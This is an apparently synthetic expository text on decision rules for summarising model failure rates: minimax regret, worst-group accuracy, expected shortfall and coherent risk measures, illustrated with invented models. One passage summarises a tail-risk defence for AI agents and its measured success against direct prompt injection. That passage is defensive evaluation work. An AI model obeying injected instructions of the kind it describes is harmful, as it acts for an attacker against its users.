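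Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small example with random noise instead of a faulty answer key. A learner must choose one number as an estimate of a distribution's mean, and its loss is the squared difference between that number and each value drawn. The first distribution always yields 0.1. The second yields 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best estimate has an expected loss of 0.25. The learner can choose from only two estimates.

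| Estimate | Expected loss, constant 0.1 | Expected loss, coin | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The worst-case criterion selects 0.6 because it is better by 0.03 on the coin, which is the noisier distribution. The result on the other distribution does not affect the choice, even though 0.6 is worse there by 0.21 and the choice therefore matters more.

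How serious this is depends on how the number will be used. If scans of some patients lack the information needed for a diagnosis, a failure rate of 40% is a real danger to them, and a regulator should know about it whether or not anyone could do better. But the same figure is little help in choosing which of three models to buy. If the failures come from a wrong answer key, the figure is useless for both purposes.

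### Subtracting the best achievable rate

Savage proposed the *minimax regret* rule as a remedy in his 1951 review of Wald's book. The *regret* of a model on a distribution is its failure rate there minus the lowest rate that any available model achieves there. The rule picks the model whose largest regret across the distributions is smallest.

The lowest failure rate is 0% on D1, D2 and D3 (model C), 4% on D4 (model A) and 8% on D5 (model B). Subtracting the lowest rate on each distribution from each model's rate gives the following regrets in percentage points, including those on the faulty D6.

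| Model | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 10 | 1 | 14 |

Model B ranks first again, and D6 no longer affects the order. In Agarwal and Zhang's example, the maximum regret is 0.03 for the estimate 0.3 and 0.21 for the estimate 0.6, so choosing the lowest maximum regret reverses the worst-case choice.

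A small maximum regret means that a model is close to the best available on every distribution. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) cites this property in favour of using minimax regret to choose medical treatments. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with Wald's criterion, although the two give the same choice only in special cases. For example, they agree when the lowest achievable failure rate is the same on every distribution, because subtracting the same constant from every failure rate does not change how the models rank.

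Agarwal and Zhang also show how to train a model for low regret using data from a single training distribution. They treat training as a game in which one player picks the distribution with the highest regret and the other adjusts the model. Suppose no input is more than B times as likely under any test distribution as in training. With n training examples, the trained model's maximum regret then exceeds the lowest possible by an amount proportional to B/√n.

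Regret is a poor basis for a release threshold because it hides failures that all the models share. If every available model failed on 90% of D5, each would have zero regret there, and a regulator who saw only the maximum regret would not know about those failures.

### How a third model can reverse the order of two others

A model's regret depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose an evaluator compares only A and C on D1 to D5. The lowest failure rates on D4 and D5 are then 4% and 18%. Model A's maximum regret is 12 points, from D5, and C's is 14 points, from D4, so A ranks first.

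Now suppose a third developer adds model E to the comparison. It fails on 60% of inputs from D1 to D4 but only 10% from D5. Nobody would release E, whose own maximum regret is 60 points, but it lowers the best failure rate on D5 from 18% to 10%. This raises model A's maximum regret to 20 points and leaves C's at 14, so C now ranks ahead of A, although neither the two models nor the evidence about them has changed.

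This violates the independence condition that Arrow imposed on voting methods. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because he thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. *Econometrics For Decision Making* quotes his objection and notes that he gave no further argument. It replies that minimax regret generally still allows a choice that no other option dominates, so the violation is not a sound reason to dismiss the rule. This is a fair defence for someone making one decision from a fixed set of options, but it doesn't help much with a public ranking, where a competitor could reverse the order of two models by submitting a third.

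*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that the violation is very widespread when people use regret. The economist Jörg Stoye has shown that eight axioms together imply minimax regret, which gives the rule a principled foundation, but the axioms have to include a weaker form of independence.

Another example from Agarwal and Zhang suggests that a poor option can influence the choice for the worse. Three models have the following losses on two distributions, where ε is a tiny positive number.

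| Model | First distribution | Second distribution | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f3 | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε |

Minimax regret selects f2, although f3 is almost as good on the first distribution and far better on the second. Agarwal and Zhang concede that f3, which the worst-case criterion selects, is arguably the right choice. Minimax regret selects f2 because f1 has a perfect score on the first distribution, which gives both f2 and f3 a large regret there. Without f1, the maximum regret of f3 would fall to ε, far below that of f2.

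An evaluator can avoid these reversals by fixing the lowest achievable failure rate on each distribution before comparing models. An audit of the answer key could provide this rate for D6, and the error rate of human experts might serve for other distributions. Each model's regret then depends only on its own failure rates, so regret is a summary rule in the sense used here. The difficulty is then estimating the achievable rates. If an estimate is too high, regret will not count some failures that a better system could avoid.

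### Worst groups in machine learning

Researchers who train image and text classifiers have for years reported worst-case risk over fixed lists of groups as *worst-group accuracy*, which is 100% minus the worst-case risk. In Waterbirds, a standard test, a model classifies pictures of birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Most training pictures show the bird against its usual background, so a model can do well by detecting water. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and the model tends to fail on birds shown against the less usual background. In an experiment from *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a classifier misclassified 2.7% of landbirds on land and 43.5% of waterbirds on land.

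Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) is a training method from around 2020. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, so it needs a group label for every training example. It takes a weighted sum of the group losses and chooses the weights that make the sum as large as possible. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) notes that this is the same as guarding against every mixture of the groups, for the reason given above.

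On Waterbirds, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports failure rates of 35.1% on the worst group and 9.3% on average for ordinary training. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists corresponding rates of 8.6% and 6.5% for Group DRO, taken from earlier work. With Group DRO, the gap between the worst group and the average shrinks from about 26 points to 2.

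WILDS, a benchmark from the same period, extended this kind of testing to shifts between training and test data that occur in practice. In one of its datasets, CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. Comments are grouped by their true label and the identities they mention. *Fisher-Glass Learning* uses only groups with at least 100 examples. It reports the highest failure rate on harmless comments that mention Black people, 56% of which the classifier wrongly called toxic. The failure rate on harmless comments that mention Muslims was 39.9%.

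### Whether worst-group scores carry over

A good worst-group score is most valuable if it predicts how well a model will do on groups that were not tested. The evidence on this from 2025 and 2026 is indirect, and much of it is discouraging.

One approach removes some groups from the training data. In the usual version of Waterbirds, 95% of training birds appear against their usual background. In a harder version all of them do, so two of the four groups are missing from training. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* gives worst-group results for both versions, converted here to failure rates in per cent. CVaR DRO and LfF concentrate training on difficult examples without using group labels.

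| Training method | 95% usual backgrounds | 100% usual backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.1 | 53.6 |
| CVaR DRO | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| LfF | 20.9 | 38.5 |

The three methods rank in the same order on both versions, but each does 15 to 19 points worse on the harder one. The score on the easier version therefore helps in choosing a training method, but it badly understates the failure rate to expect when the training data omit a group. Results from three methods on one dataset are also weak evidence for a general rule.

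Researchers have also changed the inputs within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) compares its training method with another called PDE. PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy on the original data, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the distribution of the minority group shifted, while the new method's stayed high. The new method had an advantage because its designers built it for this kind of shift and also chose the test. Still, PDE's result clearly shows that a model can score well on the listed groups and then fail on a variation of one of them.

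*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a milder result on census records after a shift in people's level of education. Despite the shift, protecting the listed groups with Group DRO reduced the worst group's failure rate to 44%, from 92% with ordinary training. A method that also allows for uncertainty within each group reduced it to 39%, but the reported uncertainty on that figure is six points, so the improvement over Group DRO may be noise.

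None of these experiments takes a model with a good score on one list of groups, such as religions, and tests it on a different kind of group, such as dialects. It is still unknown whether worst-group scores predict performance on a different kind of group.

Comparing worst-group scores between tests is risky because the highest failure rate tends to rise with the number of groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) studies image tests that combine K classes with K visual styles, giving K² groups. If failure rates were spread evenly between 0% and 20%, the expected maximum would be 16% with 4 groups (K = 2) and 19.7% with 64 (K = 8), even though the model was no worse. Small test sets also bias the maximum upward, because the highest measured rate is often partly due to bad luck.

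The same study compared three ways of choosing between trained models on validation data: by average accuracy, by the accuracy of the worst group, and by the average accuracy of the three worst groups. It measured each chosen model's worst-group accuracy on separate test data, across 50 runs for each setting. With 64 groups, choosing by the average of the three worst almost always gave the highest worst-group accuracy on the test data. The average failure rate of the few worst groups may therefore be a better guide for choosing a model than the single largest failure rate, even for someone who cares only about the worst group.

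## Expected shortfall and quantiles across test distributions

*Expected shortfall* is the average of a model's failure rates over only its few worst test distributions. It depends on the tail share α, the fraction of the reference weight that counts as "the worst". A *quantile*, called value-at-risk in finance, uses the same α but gives the failure rate at which the tail begins rather than the average within it.

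### Definitions

Unless stated otherwise, each of the n distributions has a reference weight of 1/n. The quantile at tail share α is the smallest rate t such that the distributions with failure rates above t have at most α of the total weight. For model A at α = 0.4, this quantile is 2%, because only D4 and D5 have higher rates and their combined weight is 40%.

To compute the expected shortfall, sort the rates from highest to lowest, r_(1) ≥ r_(2) ≥ ... ≥ r_(n), and average the first αn of them. For model A at α = 0.4, αn is 2 and the result is (30 + 4) / 2 = 17%. If αn isn't a whole number, the last distribution counts only in part. With k as the whole part of αn, the formula is

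ES_α = [r_(1) + ... + r_(k) + (αn − k) × r_(k+1)] / (αn).

At α = 0.3, αn is 1.5, so D5 counts fully and D4 counts half. Model A's expected shortfall is then (30 + 0.5 × 4) / 1.5 = 21.3%.

The fractional weight matters more for test sets than for share prices. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) compares several definitions that agree when losses vary continuously but can differ when single values have positive probability, as they always do on a short list. One variant averages every rate at or above the quantile. For model A at α = 0.3, it averages 30% and 4% to get 17%, the same as at α = 0.4. Rounding αn up to the next whole number has the same effect. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) rounds up when estimating expected shortfall from a sample of losses. This makes little difference with thousands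 of losses, but with five distributions it lowers model A's figure by more than four percentage points.

The table gives both rules for the three models, in per cent. Model B has 8% throughout.

| α | A, quantile | A, expected shortfall | C, quantile | C, expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 21.3 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
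| 0.8 | 1 | 9.3 | 0 | 9 |

Quantiles behave badly here. Model C's quantile is 18% at α = 0.39 and zero at α = 0.4, so a change of one point in the tail share moves C from last place to first. Acerbi and Tasche prove that expected shortfall has no such jumps and never rises as α grows. The quantile also takes no account of how bad the tail is. At α = 0.2 model A's quantile is 4% whether it fails on 30% of D5 or on all of it. (Quantiles also lack subadditivity, one of the four properties of a coherent risk measure.)

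Expected shortfall fixes this problem by averaging the quantiles over all tail shares up to α. For model A, the quantile is 30% for tail shares below 0.2 and 4% for tail shares from 0.2 to 0.3. Averaging these with weights of two to one again gives an expected shortfall of 21.3%.

Machine learning often uses another formula because it makes expected shortfall easier to minimise. Expected shortfall is the lowest value, over all thresholds v, of v + (1/α) × [w_1 max(r_1 − v, 0) + ... + w_n max(r_n − v, 0)]. Setting v to the quantile gives this minimum. For model A at α = 0.3, it is 4 + (0.2 × 26) / 0.3 = 21.3%. Once v is fixed, each term in the brackets depends on only one distribution, so a training method can treat the terms separately.

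### The largest average under a cap on the weights

Expected shortfall is also the worst case over a limited set of mixtures. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, define it as the largest possible weighted average when the weights sum to 1 and none exceeds 1/(αn). They apply this definition to single examples in a dataset, but it holds equally for test distributions. The average is largest when the worst distribution gets the maximum weight, then the next worst, until the weights sum to 1. At α = 0.3 and n = 5, the cap is two thirds, so Model A's largest average puts two thirds on D5 and one third on D4, which again gives 21.3%. With unequal reference weights, the cap on distribution i is w_i/α.

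This is the maxmin rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler with a particular set of weights, where α sets the cap on any one distribution's share of use. At α = 0.4 the cap is one half, so the developer of model A can promise a failure rate of at most 17% for any mix in which no distribution makes up more than half of use. Without that condition, the lowest rate the developer can promise is 30%.

Expected shortfall includes the average and the worst case as special cases. At α = 1, the cap on each weight is 1/n, so every distribution has weight 1/n and the result is the equally weighted average. When α is 1/n or less, the cap is at least 1 and doesn't restrict the weights, so the result is the highest failure rate.

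With few test distributions, expected shortfall equals the maximum at larger values of α than people used to finance may expect. A 5% expected shortfall over 12 test sets would average the worst 0.6 of a test set, so it is simply the failure rate on the worst one. A second set counts only when α exceeds 8.3%. The 2.5% tail that the Basel Committee prescribes for banks would differ from the maximum only with more than 40 test distributions.

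### Rankings that neither end predicts

A model's expected shortfall always lies between its average and its maximum failure rate. But a model can have a lower average and a lower maximum than another and still have a higher expected shortfall. For example, model C has a lower average than model A (7.2% against 7.6%) and a lower maximum (18% against 30%), but at α = 0.4 its expected shortfall is higher (18% against 17%).

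The sums of the worst rates explain the reversal.

| Sum of the worst | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 34 | 36 | 37 | 38 |
| C | 18 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

A fails very often on one distribution, and C fails often on two, so A does better when the tail holds about two distributions. A's expected shortfall is lower than C's for α between about 0.37 and 0.6, and higher for the rest. The sum of a model's k highest failure rates changes linearly between whole values of k, so one model's expected shortfall is at least as low as another's at every α exactly when its sum is no higher for any k from 1 to n, the number of distributions. An evaluator can check this in a minute. If neither model meets this condition, as here, their order depends on α.

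Some conclusions hold over a wide range of the tail share α. Of the three models, B has the lowest expected shortfall at every α below 0.9, and C has the lowest above 0.9.

### Why the tail of one distribution adds nothing

Also applying expected shortfall within each test distribution, to the worst inputs, adds no information beyond the failure rate when failures are yes-or-no. Suppose the system fails on a share r of inputs, with a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and take the worst share α of inputs. If r is at least α, every input in this tail is a failure, so the average loss is 1. If r is smaller, the tail contains all the failures and the rest of it is successes, so the average loss is r/α. The expected shortfall is therefore min(1, r/α), which depends on the system only through r.

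At α = 0.05, a failure rate of 1% gives an expected shortfall of 20%, 2% gives 40%, and 5% or more gives 100%. Expected shortfall here is the failure rate divided by α and capped at 100%, so it never reverses the order of two models, though it ties all those whose failure rate is α or more. Zhai and colleagues apply this to training and conclude that, among classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input, the one with the fewest errors also has the lowest expected shortfall. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) proves the same for a broader family of worst-case criteria and concludes that it is "essentially meaningless" to treat them as distinct from the average when the loss is yes-or-no.

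A training method can avoid this problem in theory by using a smoother loss, which most classifiers are trained on anyway. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) warned that the resulting classifier may be robust as measured by the smooth loss but not by its error rate.

Expected shortfall also depends on whether it is computed over single inputs or over distributions. If an evaluator mixes equal numbers of inputs from D1 to D5 and computes the expected shortfall of single failures at α = 0.4, the result is each model's average failure rate divided by 0.4, which is 19% for A, 20% for B and 18% for C. Across the five distributions, the figures are 17%, 8% and 18%. Model B ranks worst on the first set of figures and best on the second, although an evaluator could truthfully report either set as "expected shortfall at 40%".

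Expected shortfall gives an evaluator new information in three situations, including when it is applied across distributions, where the failure rates r_i take many values between 0 and 1.

Another is graded harm. Suppose one model fails on 4% of inputs with harm 1 each time, and another fails on 1% with harm 3. The second has the lower average harm, 0.03 against 0.04, but over the worst 1% of inputs its average harm is 3 and the first model's is 1. Löhr and colleagues show that graded losses can also change which answer is best. A forecaster who wants the lowest average logarithmic loss should state the true probability of an event, say 80%. If only losses above 0.5 count, the best forecast drops to about 61%, because this reduces the loss on the unlikely outcome while the larger loss on the likely outcome still doesn't exceed 0.5.

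The remaining case is a system that may answer the same input differently on different occasions, like the earlier system that failed 17% of the time on every input. Zhai and colleagues lower expected shortfall this way, by choosing at random among several classifiers that make different mistakes. This spreads failures out without reducing their number, so the result is safer only if it is worse for one user to meet the same failure every day than for five users to meet it occasionally.

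### Training for the middle ground

Before anyone applied these rules to language models, researchers used them to train classifiers for conditions they had not seen. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argued that training for the average gives fragile models and training for the worst case gives overcautious ones. They assume that the domains in the training data and those met later are random draws from one common source. A model's quantile at tail share 0.1 is then a loss that it will stay within on a new domain with probability 90%. Their method, *quantile risk minimisation*, trains the model to make this quantile as small as possible. (They label the levels by the probability of staying within the bound. The figures below are converted to tail shares.)

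With few training domains, the cumulative distribution of measured losses is a step function that assigns no probability to losses above the highest one measured. The method therefore smooths the steps into a curve whose tail extends past that loss.

One test used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and treated each camera as a domain. The task was to identify the species in each photograph from 182 possibilities, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The figures are average losses, not failure rates, so they can exceed 1.

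| Training method | Mean over test cameras | Quantile at tail share 0.1 | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, tail share 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, tail share 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, tail share 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Each tail share produced roughly the intended behaviour. Group DRO, which optimises for the worst training group, did worse than ordinary training even on the worst new camera. The lower means are surprising because ordinary training optimises the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras were harder than random draws. The second explanation would undermine the assumption behind the method.

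A second test, on the properties of molecules, had 43,793 test domains. Quantile training at tail share 0.01 cut the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16, while the mean rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053. The domains averaged only 3.6 molecules each, so the worst loss may reflect a few difficult molecules. The published quantiles for Group DRO on this test are identical to those for the wildlife cameras, apparently by mistake, so the useful comparison is with ordinary training.

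The most striking result came from an artificial task, sorting handwritten digits into low and high. Colour was a good predictor in both training domains, but its relationship to the label was reversed in the test domain. Ordinary training failed on 72.1% of test digits, Group DRO on 71.0% and quantile training on 28.6%, close to the 27.9% of a classifier given no colour information. Quantile training did this well only when it started from an ordinarily trained model; from a random start it failed on 46.6%. With just two training domains, the tail that the method minimised came almost entirely from the smoothing curve. The result therefore supports extrapolating beyond the worst measured domain more than it supports using quantiles as summaries.

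Eastwood and colleagues also ran five standard datasets with four or six domains each. They reported only averages for these, because tails can't be compared meaningfully with so few domains. An evaluator with five or twelve test sets has much the same problem. She can compute an expected shortfall over them, but she can't treat it as a forecast for a test set drawn at random from a larger population.

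**Leaving α to the user.** Singh and colleagues object to the assumption of a common source. Citing the statistician Peter Walley, they argue that using a probability distribution over domains assumes that future data will resemble past data. They prefer expected shortfall across the training domains, and they let the user choose α after training. The model takes α as an input alongside the data. During training, they look for changes that improve the model at some values of α without making it worse at any other.

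They also tested this on coloured digits, using ten training domains. Colour was the same kind of clue in most of these domains. The failure rates below are percentages.

| Training method | Colour clue as in most training domains | Colour uninformative | Colour clue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.9 | 40.8 | 71.7 |
| Group DRO | 45.9 | 35.5 | 24.5 |
| Quantile risk minimisation | 32.2 | 30.9 | 27.9 |
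| α set by the user | 4.2 | 30.5 | 29.7 |

The last row, which looks best overall, combines results from different settings. The 4.2% comes from α = 1 and the other two figures from α near zero. A user can get all three results only if she knows which kind of domain she is facing, whereas the other methods' results don't depend on this knowledge. The figures suggest that one model can be adjusted to different levels of risk aversion with little loss in performance, which is useful if somebody is able to choose among them.

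Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of guessing α wrongly. For each model, they took the largest gap, over all α, between its expected shortfall and that of a model trained for that α. In a forecast of hourly bicycle rentals, the largest gap was 4.81 for a model trained for the average, 0.66 for one trained for the worst case and 0.42 for their own model. The order was the same on simulated data. Guessing too boldly, as in training for the average, produced larger gaps than guessing too cautiously. Part of this difference probably comes from the measure itself, because expected shortfall is largest at small α and errors there produce the biggest gaps.

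**Tail costs in agent workflows.** Work from 2025 and 2026 applies measures between the average and the worst case to language models, sometimes without naming them. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, for example, reports averages over the worst sub-tasks, which are expected shortfalls with αn equal to 1, 3 or 5. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a tail measure while an AI agent is running. An agent here is a language model that calls tools to carry out a task in several steps. Before each step, the system samples several possible outcomes and gives each a cost, based partly on fixed rules (such as a check for secret data being sent to an outside address) and partly on a language model's judgement. It then averages the costs in the worst 5% or so, with more weight on the higher ones. Such a weighted tail average is a *spectral risk measure*, and expected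 shortfall is the version with equal weights in the tail.

The whole task has a single risk budget, so risky early steps leave less for later ones. If a step's tail risk exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects that step and tries another. If repeated attempts fail, it stops and gives a safe reply.

Pan and colleagues tested four language models against direct prompt injection, in which the attacker's instruction arrives with the user's request. Averaged over the four models, the attack succeeded 76.9% of the time with no defence and 45.2% with the full system. When they replaced the tail measure with a plain average, the success rate was 78.9%, no better than with no defence. When they kept the tail measure but removed the extra weight on the highest costs, it was 62.5%.

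If the budget stayed the same, the comparison makes the tail measure look better than it is. A plain average of costs is never higher than their tail average, so the system would have let more steps through under the plain average for that reason alone. However, leniency does not explain why performance on tasks without any attack also fell under the plain average, from 79.5% to 72.25% for GPT-4o. A more lenient check should have left that performance unchanged or raised it.

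These costs are graded, so the result for yes-or-no outcomes doesn't apply. Short lists are still a problem, because with ten sampled outcomes and a 5% tail, the system's formula keeps only the costliest one.

### Who should choose α, and on what grounds

The best-justified way to choose α is from the cap on the weights. If an operator's records suggest that no distribution will ever exceed some share s of use, then α = 1/(ns) makes expected shortfall the highest failure rate that any permitted mix can produce. For five distributions and s = 50%, α is 0.4. Other people can check this reasoning against the records. However, it applies the same cap to every distribution, which wastes information if the operator knows more about some than others. Knowing that D5 never exceeds 5% of use bounded model A's average at 5.3%, far below any figure that a common cap gives.

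Liu, Huang and colleagues (2022) give a second basis for choosing α in *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals*. If a minority makes up a share α of the population, its average loss cannot exceed the expected shortfall at α over individuals, even when the data don't record who belongs to it. An evaluator can therefore set α to the size of the smallest group they want to protect. For yes-or-no failures, the formula gives an upper bound on the group's failure rate. A system that fails 2% of people could be failing up to 40% of a group that makes up 5% of the population. The overall rate doesn't show whether this is happening, and better data on the group would be more useful than the bound.

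Pan and colleagues tried different tail levels and settled on about 5% as a good compromise, because a wider tail let the agent complete more tasks but also let more attacks succeed. This is a reasonable way to tune a product, but it would be circular as a basis for a public pass mark, because the level would depend on how well the current product performs.

Whatever the reason for choosing a given α, it means little without the reference weights. With equal weights and α = 0.1, model A has an expected shortfall of 30% and comes last. With the earlier use shares as weights (70, 10, 10, 9 and 1%), the worst tenth is all of D4 and D5, and A comes first with 6.6%, against 8% for B and 18% for C. Löhr and colleagues point out, in the context of training, that expected shortfall protects against bad outcomes under a given distribution but not against being wrong about the distribution. They therefore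 set the tail share separately from the number of alternative distributions to regard as plausible. An evaluator who lowers α because she doubts her weights is confusing these two settings, and she may still fail to account for the mix of distributions that occurs.

Singh and colleagues think the operator, such as the doctor in their example, should decide how much caution is enough. They would have the operator set a single α rather than a weight for each domain, because people setting weights freely might favour the domains on which the model does well, and α does not allow that. They concede that operators may not know how risk-averse they are. Their case is strongest when failures harm the operator's own patients or customers. If failures harm outsiders, as when a model helps an attacker, the operator has no special claim to decide, and a regulator is the better choice.

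If α is chosen after the results are known, the developer is the worst person to choose it. The maker of model A could pick α = 0.5, which looks neutral, and report an expected shortfall of 14% against C's 14.4%. Fixing α before testing prevents this, as does publishing all n failure rates, which lets any reader compute the expected shortfall at every level. Liu and colleagues recommend judging models under several risk measures. For a short list of tests, this takes one row of figures per model, giving the average failure rate on the worst test, the worst two, and so on up to all n. Labels such as "the average of the two worst of five tests" are also less misleading than percentages, which can suggest a tail that nobody sampled.

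## Coherent risk measures: the four axioms and what they imply

Evaluators can also choose between the average, the worst case and expected shortfall by listing the properties that any reasonable rule should have, then checking which rules have them all. The best-known such list in finance is the four axioms that Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999.

### The four axioms

Suppose the future will be one of finitely many states, such as a recession or a sudden rise in interest rates. The loss X on a financial position is then a list of numbers, one for each state, with losses positive and profits negative. A risk measure ρ turns this list into a single number, ρ(X), which a regulator can treat as the capital the holder needs. The measure is *coherent* if it satisfies all four axioms for all losses X and Y.

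| Axiom | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every state, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for every constant c |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for every λ > 0 |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) |

Monotonicity means that if one position loses at least as much as another in every state, it needs at least as much capital. Expected loss plus one standard deviation is a plausible risk measure that violates this axiom. A free lottery ticket that pays £100 with probability 1% can't lose money, yet its risk on this measure is about £9, while the risk of holding nothing is zero.

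Translation invariance puts risk in units of money. An unavoidable fee of £1 million raises the capital requirement by £1 million, and adding £1 million in cash lowers it by the same amount. If the holder adds ρ(X) in cash to the position, the requirement falls to zero.

Positive homogeneity means that doubling every holding doubles the risk. Of the four axioms, it is the most doubtful for very large positions. An investor who owns a tenth of a company can't sell the shares quickly without pushing down the price, so doubling that holding may more than double the risk. Some later researchers therefore require only a weaker condition, that the risk of a mixture of two positions is no greater than the weighted average of their risks.

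Subadditivity means that merging two positions creates no extra risk. If a measure lacks this property, a bank may be able to reduce its capital requirement by splitting itself into subsidiaries. The property also lets a head office set a risk limit for each trading desk and know that the risk of the whole bank will not exceed the sum of the limits.

The quantile fails this last test. Suppose two loans each have a 4% chance of default, the defaults are independent, and each would cost £100. At a tail share of 5%, each loan has a quantile of zero, because its chance of default is below 5%. The chance that at least one loan defaults is 7.84%, so the quantile for the pair is £100. If the quantile set capital requirements, two banks with one loan each would need no capital, while one bank with both loans would need £100. Expected shortfall is £80 for each loan, and merging the loans lowers the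 total from £160 to £103.20.

### The largest expected loss over a set of probabilities

When there are finitely many states, a risk measure is coherent exactly when some set 𝒫 of probability measures on the states gives

ρ(X) = max { E_P[X] : P in 𝒫 },

where E_P[X] is the expected loss if the states have the probabilities in P. Artzner and colleagues described their result as showing the "universality of scenario-based methods". Gilboa and Schmeidler had earlier derived a rule of the same form from axioms about preferences.

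Every rule of this form is coherent. The expected loss under a single P satisfies all four axioms, and taking the maximum over several measures preserves them. It preserves subadditivity because ρ(X + Y) has to use the same P for both positions, while ρ(X) and ρ(Y) can each use the P that is worst for that position.

The converse requires a little geometry. A loss over m states is a point in m-dimensional space. Positive homogeneity and subadditivity together make ρ a convex function, so for any X there is a linear function L that equals ρ at X and never exceeds it anywhere else. Write this function as L(Y) = p_1 Y_1 + ... + p_m Y_m. The other two axioms force the coefficients to be probabilities:

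- Let Y be a profit of 1 in state j and zero elsewhere. By monotonicity, ρ(Y) ≤ ρ(0) = 0. Since L(Y) = −p_j and L never exceeds ρ, p_j cannot be negative.
- By translation invariance, a certain loss of 1 has risk 1 and a certain profit of 1 has risk −1. The sum of the coefficients is therefore at most 1 and at least 1.

Each L is thus an expected loss under some probability measure. Collecting one such measure for every X gives the set 𝒫.

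The theorem applies to test results if each test distribution is a state and its failure rate r_i is the loss in that state. A probability measure then assigns a weight to each test distribution. With equal reference weights, the three main summary rules correspond to the sets of measures below.

| Rule | Set of weights | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Only the equal weights, 1/n each | 7.6% |
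| Expected shortfall, α = 0.4 | All weights with none above 1/(αn), here 50% | 17% |
| Worst case | All possible weights | 30% |

All three rules are coherent, so coherence gives no reason to prefer one to another. It excludes very little. A rule that reports the failure rate on D1 and ignores the other four distributions is also coherent, because its set contains only the measure that puts all the weight on D1. An equal blend of the average and the worst case, which gives 18.8% for model A, is coherent too.

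The theorem is more useful for describing the choice. Picking a coherent rule amounts to picking a set of weights. An evaluator can defend that set with evidence about how people will use the system, which is easier than defending a formula directly.

### Risk measures for several given distributions

Treating each test distribution as a single state keeps only its failure rate. Wang and Ziegel instead treat the individual outcomes as states and assume several given probability distributions over them, Q_1, ..., Q_n. They argue that a single distribution often describes a risk badly. For example, a lottery ticket and an insurance contract may have the same distribution of profits and losses, but the insurance pays out when something has gone wrong for its holder.

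They extend expected shortfall to this setting in four ways. Let ES_i be the expected shortfall of the loss under Q_i at tail share α.

- **Average-ES** is the plain average, (ES_1 + ... + ES_n) / n.
- **Max-ES** is the largest of ES_1, ..., ES_n.
- **Integral Max-ES** takes the largest of the n quantiles at each tail share between 0 and α, then averages these maxima over that range.
- **Replicated Max-ES** draws one loss independently from each distribution, keeps the largest, and takes the expected shortfall of that largest loss.

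For any loss, each measure on this list is at least as high as the one before it. With only one distribution, all four equal ordinary expected shortfall.

The table gives their values in per cent for the three invented models, with α = 0.4 within each distribution.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-ES | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Max-ES | 75 | 20 | 45 |
| Integral Max-ES | 75 | 20 | 45 |
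| Replicated Max-ES | 88.6 | 85.2 | 81.9 |

For yes-or-no failures, the expected shortfall within one distribution is the failure rate divided by α, capped at 100%. Model A's five rates of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 30% therefore become 2.5, 2.5, 5, 10 and 75%, with an average of 19% and a maximum of 75%. Integral Max-ES is also 75%, because D5 has the highest quantile, or ties for it, at every tail share.

In a batch with one input from each distribution, Model A fails on at least one of the five inputs with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.70, or about 35.5%. Dividing by 0.4 gives a replicated Max-ES of 88.6%.

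These figures are not comparable with model A's earlier expected shortfall of 17%, which averages over the worst 40% of distributions rather than inputs or batches.

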